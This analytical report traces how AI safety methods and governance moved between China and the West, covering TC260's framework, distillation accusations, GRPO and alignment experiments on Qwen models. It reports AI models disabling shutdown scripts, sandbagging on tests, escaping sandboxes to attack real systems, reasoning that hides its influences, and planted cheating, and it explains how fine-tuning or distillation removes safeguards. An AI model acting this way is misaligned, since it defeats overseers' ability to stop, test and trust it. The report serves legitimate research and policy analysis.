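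Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies were involved. The biggest structural change is that AI agents and robots now have their own risk categories. An appendix on agents recommends giving each agent a unique identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when its work ends.

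TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes loss of control in much more concrete terms. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. A section on model safety covers models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real computer systems.

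### Where the warnings came from

TC260 attributes these examples only to unnamed "industry reports" and research. Some are specific enough to trace, at least tentatively.

| Warning in version 3.0 | Closest earlier source | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| A model changes or disables a script meant to shut it down | Palisade Research's 2025 experiments, in which OpenAI's o3 did this | Strong: the detail is unusual |
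| A model breaks out of a test and attacks real systems to improve its score | Reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Strong: the details match a widely reported event |
| A model performs badly on purpose in a test | Apollo Research's 2024 experiments on Claude models and OpenAI's o1 | Moderate: other laboratories reported similar behaviour |
| AI improves itself faster than people can control | No single source | Weak: the general idea dates back to at least 1965 |

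Palisade and Apollo are Western research organizations that look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. In Palisade's experiments, a model working through a series of mathematics problems received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. In some runs, o3 rewrote the shutdown script so it could continue. TC260's description closely matches this, though its drafters could have read about it in the Chinese press.

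The Hugging Face case stands out because TC260 published version 3.0 only two months after the attack. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the company's systems, and METR concluded that their activity seemed to focus mainly on how the test was scored. Chinese officials may have learned of the danger partly from Chinese models, which would weaken the link. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing software, at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that bypass sandboxes and attack outside systems.

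The warning about self-improvement cannot be traced to a particular paper. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that designs better machines, and the 2024 Beijing statement included a red line on self-improvement. Chinese laboratories also use AI to write code and train models, so their staff can observe the trend directly. The warning could also plausibly have come through Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested models for uncontrolled AI research in 2025. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of TC260's new AI safety working group in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China. It is unclear how much of version 3.0 that group wrote.

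TC260's document combines foreign findings about dangerous models with the Chinese government's own concerns about information and technological dependence. TC260 classes foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies. It also criticises closed models because their developers decide on safeguards alone and outsiders can't easily check them, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and may never install a fix. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles for trustworthy AI.

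### Guidance and binding rules

Version 3.0 imposes no obligations on companies. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that TC260 asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to be present. Binding duties come from other rules, such as the Interim Measures on generative AI, but those cover services offered to the public. Zhao notes that releasing weights alone may not count as offering such a service. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model could therefore fall outside the rules that would apply if it ran the same model as a chatbot.

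The guidance may still have practical effects. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence without rushing out new laws. After the 2024 version, TC260 listed the technical standards it planned to write to implement the framework. The Standard reports that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and that a May 2026 government policy already requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents. If the mandatory standard includes tests for sandbox escape, part of version 3.0 will become enforceable.

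The guidance is also useful in diplomacy. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who cited version 3.0 the day after its release, when journalists asked about American researchers' warnings. This diplomatic use gives the government a reason to keep up with foreign findings whether or not Chinese companies apply them.

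### Company frameworks and Zhipu's staged release

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's list of twelve includes Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

The Future of Life Institute's documents are inconsistent on whether Zhipu has a framework. Its review of the Seoul commitments credits Zhipu with one, but its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) names documents only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu may have published a statement that one reviewer accepted and another did not consider detailed enough. METR's omission of Zhipu supports the stricter view.

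Zhipu has since done more than its domestic competitors. In November 2026, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) as a companion to the Shanghai framework. It argues that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A developer cannot withdraw weights after releasing them, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model to people who could not have removed them themselves.

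Developers should therefore test the most dangerous version that someone could make of a model. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 study of this problem, in which OpenAI trained an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse. They also cite Western research on making safeguards last. In one study, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. Leaving such knowledge out of the pre-training data held up better, although a user could still supply it in a prompt. These citations make this the best-documented case of Western safety research informing a Chinese company's framework.

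Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor to the Shanghai method, society's ability to withstand harm, and want developers to make a holistic judgment instead of passing a test for each factor. They also recommend lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, because such models add little to what people can already do. These recommendations are hard to apply because a model can be well below the frontier and still exceed the lower danger threshold for open weights. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind American models, so a Chinese developer could cite that gap to justify lighter checks and avoid much of the testing that the lower threshold calls for. Tse and colleagues do acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up over several releases.

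Zhipu applied part of this approach to GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to approved security partners for testing in controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is a real restriction for a company that competes through open releases. However, the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Zhipu to handling its next model the same way.

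As of November 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent do not appear to have published frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and they have not explained why. One likely reason is that Chinese regulators focus on content, so a company gains little in China from having its own policy on catastrophic risk. Official advice has not presented such risks as urgent either. In November 2025 CAICT, the state institute behind the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near future.

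Commercial pressure may also make companies less likely to promise caution in advance. Zhao notes that companies have reason to release products faster when their funding depends on growth, and a published threshold could force a company to delay its most valuable model. This pressure does not rule out caution, since Zhipu staged its release even though it is listed on the stock market.

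## Transfer through model outputs and purchased data

A Chinese model can behave like an American one even if nobody at its developer has read an American paper. The developer may have trained it on the American model's answers, or bought data that annotators had labeled for an American company. American laboratories and government agencies say that several Chinese developers have copied answers from American models on a very large scale. There is much less evidence that developers have bought such labeled data.

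### How distillation works

When Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described distillation in 2015, the model in training (the student) learned to match the probabilities that a second model (the teacher) gave to every possible output. DeepSeek merges its expert models for V4 in this way. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually see only text, so a company that wants to copy a competitor's model has to send it prompts, save the answers and fine-tune the student to reproduce them. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, the student's loss is

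$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where π_S is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Suppose a user asks about mixing two cleaning products and the teacher's answer begins with "Never". If the student gives that word a probability of 0.25, its loss for the word is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69.

Training on another model's outputs is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model generates the examples instead of people. For this reason, the American researcher Nathan Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", according to *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critique of American policy from Fudan University in China.

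A saved answer doesn't show how likely the teacher was to give a different one. If a teacher refuses a borderline request 70 percent of the time, a developer that asks once will probably record a refusal, and the student will learn to refuse more often than the teacher does.

A teacher model can grade answers as well as write them, so a Western model can replace human annotators in RLHF or DPO. COIG-P openly used models including GPT-4o to write and score the answers in its dataset.

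### What the student picks up

A student model learns the teacher's style, reasoning and refusals only as far as they appear in the saved text. A developer that wants a model to code better will send coding prompts, which the teacher has little reason to refuse, and will probably delete any refusals as useless. The student doesn't learn safeguards outside the teacher, such as a filter that withdraws an answer before anyone can save it or a provider's decision to close a suspicious account.

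In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to test what the models would learn from them. Crowdworkers rated the fine-tuned models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that were rare in the training data. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style much better than its knowledge. They also picked up some of its caution, writing less toxic text than before.

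Refusals are more fragile. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on the data behind Stanford's Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions answered by an OpenAI model. Meta had trained the chat model to refuse dangerous requests. After the fine-tuning, its share of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. The data were harmless and came from an aligned model, but they contained many examples of complying and hardly any of refusing.

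Training on distilled reasoning may have a similar effect. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which made them much better at mathematics. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, later compared the models before and after this training on a Chinese safety benchmark and reported adverse effects. R1 was weak on safety, so the smaller models may have lost their existing safety behavior or learned R1's weaknesses.

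*Subliminal Learning* (2025) reports that a model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy of the same model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful tendencies also spread this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. But the effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A Chinese model with its own base is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's traits from unrelated data, and would have to learn them from the content of Claude's answers.

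These results partly support Anthropic's warning, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports no test of a distilled model in that document, and its warning applies best to developers that add no safety training after distillation. Chinese companies know how to do such training themselves.

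### The accusations

In 2025, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that Chinese companies were trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026).

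Later that month, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had gained access to it through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made further accusations in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figure for Alibaba comes from that report, as cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

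| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the developer sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | AI agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million (May to July 2026) | Capabilities for its Qwen models |

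CyberScoop notes that the September report accuses seven Chinese laboratories in all, including Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) counts five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a substantial amount of post-training data. Alibaba used about 150,000 preference pairs for DPO in Qwen2.5. The company's alleged 151 million exchanges are about 300 times the number of examples in Qwen2's supervised fine-tuning, although an agent can use dozens of exchanges on a single task and a developer may discard most of what it collects.

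Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly one every 100 seconds from each account around the clock, which no human customer would sustain.

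On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's second report, the US government made its own accusations in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai startup StepFun took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. By mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies believed that Zhipu had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

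Almost everything on these lists is a commercial capability, such as coding, mathematics or customer service. The accusers do not describe a Chinese company collecting Claude's refusals to make its own model safer. The closest example is Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics. DeepSeek's models would then have learned from Claude's words but followed Chinese content rules. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related remark by Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, who said in April 2026 that distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

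### Denials and doubts

China's Commerce Ministry called the American charge groundless. It said distillation is common practice worldwide and accused the United States of "double standards", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Rozen and Vicens report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026) that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. Neither ministry addressed the details about accounts and traffic, and four of the companies did not immediately reply to AP.

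Fudan University makes the case about double standards more fully. Stanford built Alpaca, and Berkeley built the chatbot Vicuna, with outputs from OpenAI's models, and nobody called it theft. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to distillation itself, but Anthropic and the agencies accept it as a legitimate technique and object to false accounts and broken terms of use. Fudan also argues that distillation cannot transfer a model's architecture, and points to DeepSeek's own inventions for processing long texts efficiently. That is true, and it weakens the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. But a model trained on another model's outputs can still copy the way it refuses requests, even if their architectures differ.

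The agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list a dozen models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of the listed models existed. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to run.

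Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, as alleged, but it would have had little time to do so. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and British and American testers were already evaluating K3 in July, so any Fable 5 data would have entered late in K3's training. Anthropic confirms that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

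DeepSeek's peer-reviewed report on R1 gives a more specific defence than either ministry. The company wrote that the web pages used to pre-train V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added such material in the last phase of pre-training. This would explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when first released. The statement concerns pre-training, whereas the agencies allege that DeepSeek gathered data for fine-tuning.

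The evidence that people at several Chinese companies used Claude heavily and covertly is fairly strong, although outsiders cannot inspect the account data and Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, has an interest in the conclusion. How much the resulting data improved any particular model is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI sector as a whole.

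### Labeled data for resale

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article based on conversations in Beijing, describes a trade in labeled data. A leading laboratory (the hypothetical example is Google's Gemini team) pays a vendor about $10 million for a premium dataset and one or two months of exclusive use. The vendor can then sell part of it to companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax for $1 million to $2 million. The article's sources thought this worked better than distillation because the buyer gets the expert judgments directly instead of inferring them from another model's answers.

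This account is anecdotal, since the newsletter calls it off the record and names no vendor, contract or dataset. Baichuan's experience is also some reason for caution, because preference data built on other models' answers did not improve its reward model. If the trade exists, though, it would be very hard to detect. Annotators follow their client's instructions on what counts as a good or harmful answer, and a reward model trained on their work would reflect those instructions even if the client had never published them. A Chinese model trained with that reward model could then match an American company's preferences even if its developer had copied nothing from the company's papers or its chatbot's answers.

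### Which evidence survives

Distillation most weakens arguments based on a model's behaviour. When a Chinese model refuses requests about fraud as reliably as an American one, a test of the finished model cannot show whether its developer used a published method, copied refusals from Claude or GPT, or did both. If The Straits Times is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations to Claude, some customers may have received Claude's replies, and anyone testing those services would have risked measuring Claude instead of the developer's model. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, avoid that risk.

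The developers' own accounts are much stronger evidence. Zhipu described how RLHF made ChatGLM forget its name and how many servers the training took, details it could not have learned by collecting a chatbot's answers. The agencies also say the campaigns began in late 2024, after all four Chinese RLHF accounts had appeared. The evidence that Alibaba used DPO is equally strong, because Alibaba explains in its reports where the preference pairs came from and cites Stanford's work. Even if some of the answers had come from Claude, Alibaba would still have needed the DPO loss to train on them.

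Of the methods covered here, constitutional AI at DeepSeek is the hardest to separate from transfer through model outputs, because the company disclosed so little about how it used the method. DeepSeek's citation of Anthropic still counts as stated use. But a polite, explanatory refusal from V3 doesn't show how DeepSeek applied the method, because V3 could have learned that style from ChatGPT's answers on the web. And if DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as Anthropic alleges, its later models may reflect some of Claude's judgments, regardless of the principles DeepSeek wrote down.

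A model's behaviour may become even less useful for judging whether it was trained on another model's answers. According to Help Net Security, the agencies advise American companies to secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for instance by varying the reasoning or making the style inconsistent. A student trained on those answers would differ from its teacher, so a lack of resemblance would not show that the developer had done its own work.

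## Chinese methods and models in Western alignment research

Research has also moved from China to the West. Western developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek published in February 2024. Western alignment researchers experiment on Qwen and DeepSeek models because they can download them. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that could make future models harder to obtain.

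### From PPO to GRPO

GRPO is a modified form of PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI and the first Chinese developers used for RLHF. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO changes a model according to the *advantage* of each action, which is the amount by which its reward exceeded the expected reward. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the objective, here in slightly simpler notation:

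$$\text{maximize} \quad E\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\right]$$

*A* is the advantage, and ρ is the new probability of the token divided by its probability before the update. If *A* is 1 and ε is 0.2, making the token 10 percent more likely raises the objective from 1 to 1.1. Beyond 20 percent, the objective stays at 1.2, so training doesn't reward a larger change in one update.

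In PPO, the expected reward comes from a value model, which is usually about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train, because a reward model typically scores only the finished answer while the value model has to make an estimate at every token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with an average. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the advantage of answer *i* is

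$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the first and last answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely. If only the first answer is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

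GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but moves the penalty out of the reward and into the objective. Shao and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for this penalty. Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory but doesn't reduce the time spent generating answers, and DeepSeek sampled 64 of them for each question.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its score on the MATH competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. On CMATH, a Chinese-language test, it rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent, although the training questions were in English. The work did not concern safety, but the algorithm works with any source of rewards, and Alibaba soon used it with a reward model whose criteria included harmlessness.

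GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek's R1 models. *DeepSeek* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero as the first model to attempt better reasoning solely through large-scale GRPO training, without prior supervised fine-tuning. Western developers quickly adopted the method. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it for its open model OLMo 2 32B in March 2025, and Mistral used it for Magistral in June, after removing the drift penalty. Both stated in their own accounts that they used GRPO.

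Western researchers would probably have had a similar method without DeepSeek's paper. In the same month, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published *Back to Basics*, which also dropped the value model and compared each answer with the average of the others in its group. DeepSeek's version probably spread further because the company had demonstrated it on a famous model, R1.

### Experiments on Qwen and DeepSeek models

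Researchers who use a model through an online service can usually see only its answers. With the model's weights, they can also retrain it, record and alter its internal activity, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the experiment. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 depended on access to weights to different degrees.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached its answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 the same questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent, so a supervisor who relies on the written reasoning would often be misled. The experiment required readable reasoning but not access to the model's weights. R1 was suitable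 because it displays its reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI's o1 showed users only a summary.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed a weaker form of the effect. Soligo, Turner and colleagues then investigated its cause in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model.

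They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes, for harmful and harmless answers. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction, *v*, associated with misbehaviour. They could then remove that component from a set of activations *h*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

where *v* has length 1. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A direction taken from one misaligned version of the model also suppressed misbehaviour in versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. This suggests that different kinds of bad training data can produce much the same internal change, which a developer might learn to detect. Customers of an online service cannot normally see or edit activations, so the researchers could not have done this with GPT-4o.

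The third study, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used both a Chinese model and a Chinese method. The researchers, from Princeton University, the University of Illinois and the American company Thinking Machines Lab, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a false clue, such as a claim that a senior MIT researcher had endorsed a wrong answer. They then tried to remove this behavior.

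They compared several ways of removing the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on 1,000 questions with false clues, each paired with honest reasoning and the correct answer. In GRPO, it wrote four answers to each question and received +1 for the correct option and −1 for the planted one. The researchers also devised a GRPO variant called PEARL, which starts some answers partway through a recorded attempt to cheat so that the model learns to recover. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a false clue turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one.

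| Model version | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 19.8 |
| After training to cheat | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| Then supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Then GRPO | 6.6 | 74.8 |
| Then supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Then PEARL | 2.0 | 1.6 |

GRPO alone worked on the American model, gpt-oss-20b, but failed completely on the Chinese one, Qwen. One likely reason is that when a model almost always cheats, the answers in a group often don't vary, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If the model cheats 90 percent of the time, all four answers will be dishonest for about two thirds of the questions. He et al. make a similar point when they explain why a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand can help. But gpt-oss-20b cheated almost as often, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The models also differ in size, and the failure may not be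 specific to Qwen.

The researchers then tried to bring the cheating back by training the repaired models further, either on the original bad examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. PEARL's repairs lasted longest in most settings, though supervised fine-tuning was more durable when the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on many cheating examples. Durability matters for open models because their users often continue to train them. The experiment depended on open weights throughout, from planting the fault to testing whether it would return. However, a deliberately planted fault may be easier to remove than one that a developer created by accident and does not fully understand.

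### Datasets and joint research

Western researchers have also reused Chinese safety data. The best example is BeaverTails, a collection of human safety judgments from Peking University that accompanied its work on Safe RLHF. In 2024 the Allen Institute used it and related data from the same group to test WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and answers. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada tested their defence by training models on harmful answers from BeaverTails, as an attacker might.

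Both groups reused Peking University's data, which did not require adopting its training method. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, an open-weight classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. There is much less evidence that Western alignment researchers rely on Qwen3Guard than that they rely on BeaverTails.

Some papers have both Chinese and Western authors. Researchers in Manchester and Sheffield worked on the COIG-P preference dataset, and one of the lead researchers on Xiong and colleagues' review of DeepSeek's methods works at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia. These examples do not show how common such collaboration is in AI safety. Zhao and colleagues' citation counts do not show this either, because they cover machine learning as a whole and stop three years before GRPO was introduced.

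### If either side published less

If Western researchers published less, they would also lose what others build on their work. DeepSeek's GRPO paper took its clipping from PPO, its drift penalty from InstructGPT and its main test problems from American benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton and Illinois then built PEARL on GRPO. Cohere's parallel work suggests that withholding a paper would not necessarily delay such work for long, since others may rediscover the idea, but they might not publish it either.

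The more immediate risk is on the Chinese side, where the government gave mixed signals in 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Later that month President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but in the same speech he demanded security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a compromise in which developers release basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

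On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached;
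- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, as four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports a further condition, that the model was trained on data important to national security or the economy. But *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats such data as a separate ground for control.

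The models used in most alignment experiments would fall well below the size limit. Qwen3-4B has one five-hundredth of the parameters needed to reach it. The effect of the ranking condition is harder to predict, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count and a small model could meet it through heavy use alone.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The draft is less clear about the first release of a new model. The ministry has promised automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI, which implies that some releases will need one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal find a similar promise for cross-border research collaboration. In early December the controls were still a proposal, but a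 temporary duty to register exports had applied since October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of that duty as unsettled.

The draft also covers some safety tools. According to Akin, systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98 percent accuracy would need an export licence. A Chinese laboratory could therefore face more paperwork when sharing a detector that meets this threshold than when sharing a less accurate one.

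Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services. This exception would still allow experiments like Anthropic's, in which researchers only need to read what R1 writes. But it would not let researchers use a restricted model to repeat the work on Qwen2.5's activations or He and colleagues' retraining. Outside tests such as CAISI's would also suffer, because testers with access only through an online service would have trouble telling whether a model's good behavior came from its training or from filters.

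Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The proposed controls may have influenced them, but Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Alibaba had already withheld its best model by April, apparently for business reasons.

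The same newsletter estimates that Chinese laboratories supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, expects that losing them could devastate start-ups and research institutions abroad. That is probably too strong for alignment research, because researchers would keep the weights they had already downloaded and could replace Qwen with Western models such as gpt-oss in many experiments. The loss would grow as those older models fell behind, because some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in more capable ones. Researchers would also have fewer independently trained models for checking results. For example, He and colleagues would have missed GRPO's failure if they had tested it only on gpt-oss-20b.

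## What the cases imply for deliberate sharing

Deliberate sharing means that a government or laboratory chooses to give a rival safety knowledge the rival would not otherwise have. None of the cases fits this definition, because Western researchers published the methods and policies for anyone to read. The cases are still the best available evidence of what Chinese developers do with safety knowledge once they have it.

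### The cases compared

Each interval in the table runs from the Western publication or event to the Chinese documents that show uptake.

| Case | Interval | Evidence of borrowing | Kept | Dropped | Better product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 18 to 25 months | Stated use by four developers | Reward model and PPO | Western annotators' judgments, as far as the developers disclose | Yes |
| DPO | 4 to 14 months | Stated use | The loss function | The main simplification, since Alibaba kept a reward model | Probably, mostly in mathematics and code |
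| Constitutional AI | 19 to 24 months | Stated use, with few details | A model that applies principles or judges answers | A public list of principles | Probably |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 7 months after Seoul | Resemblance | Red-teaming and disclosure | Thresholds and the promise to stop | No |
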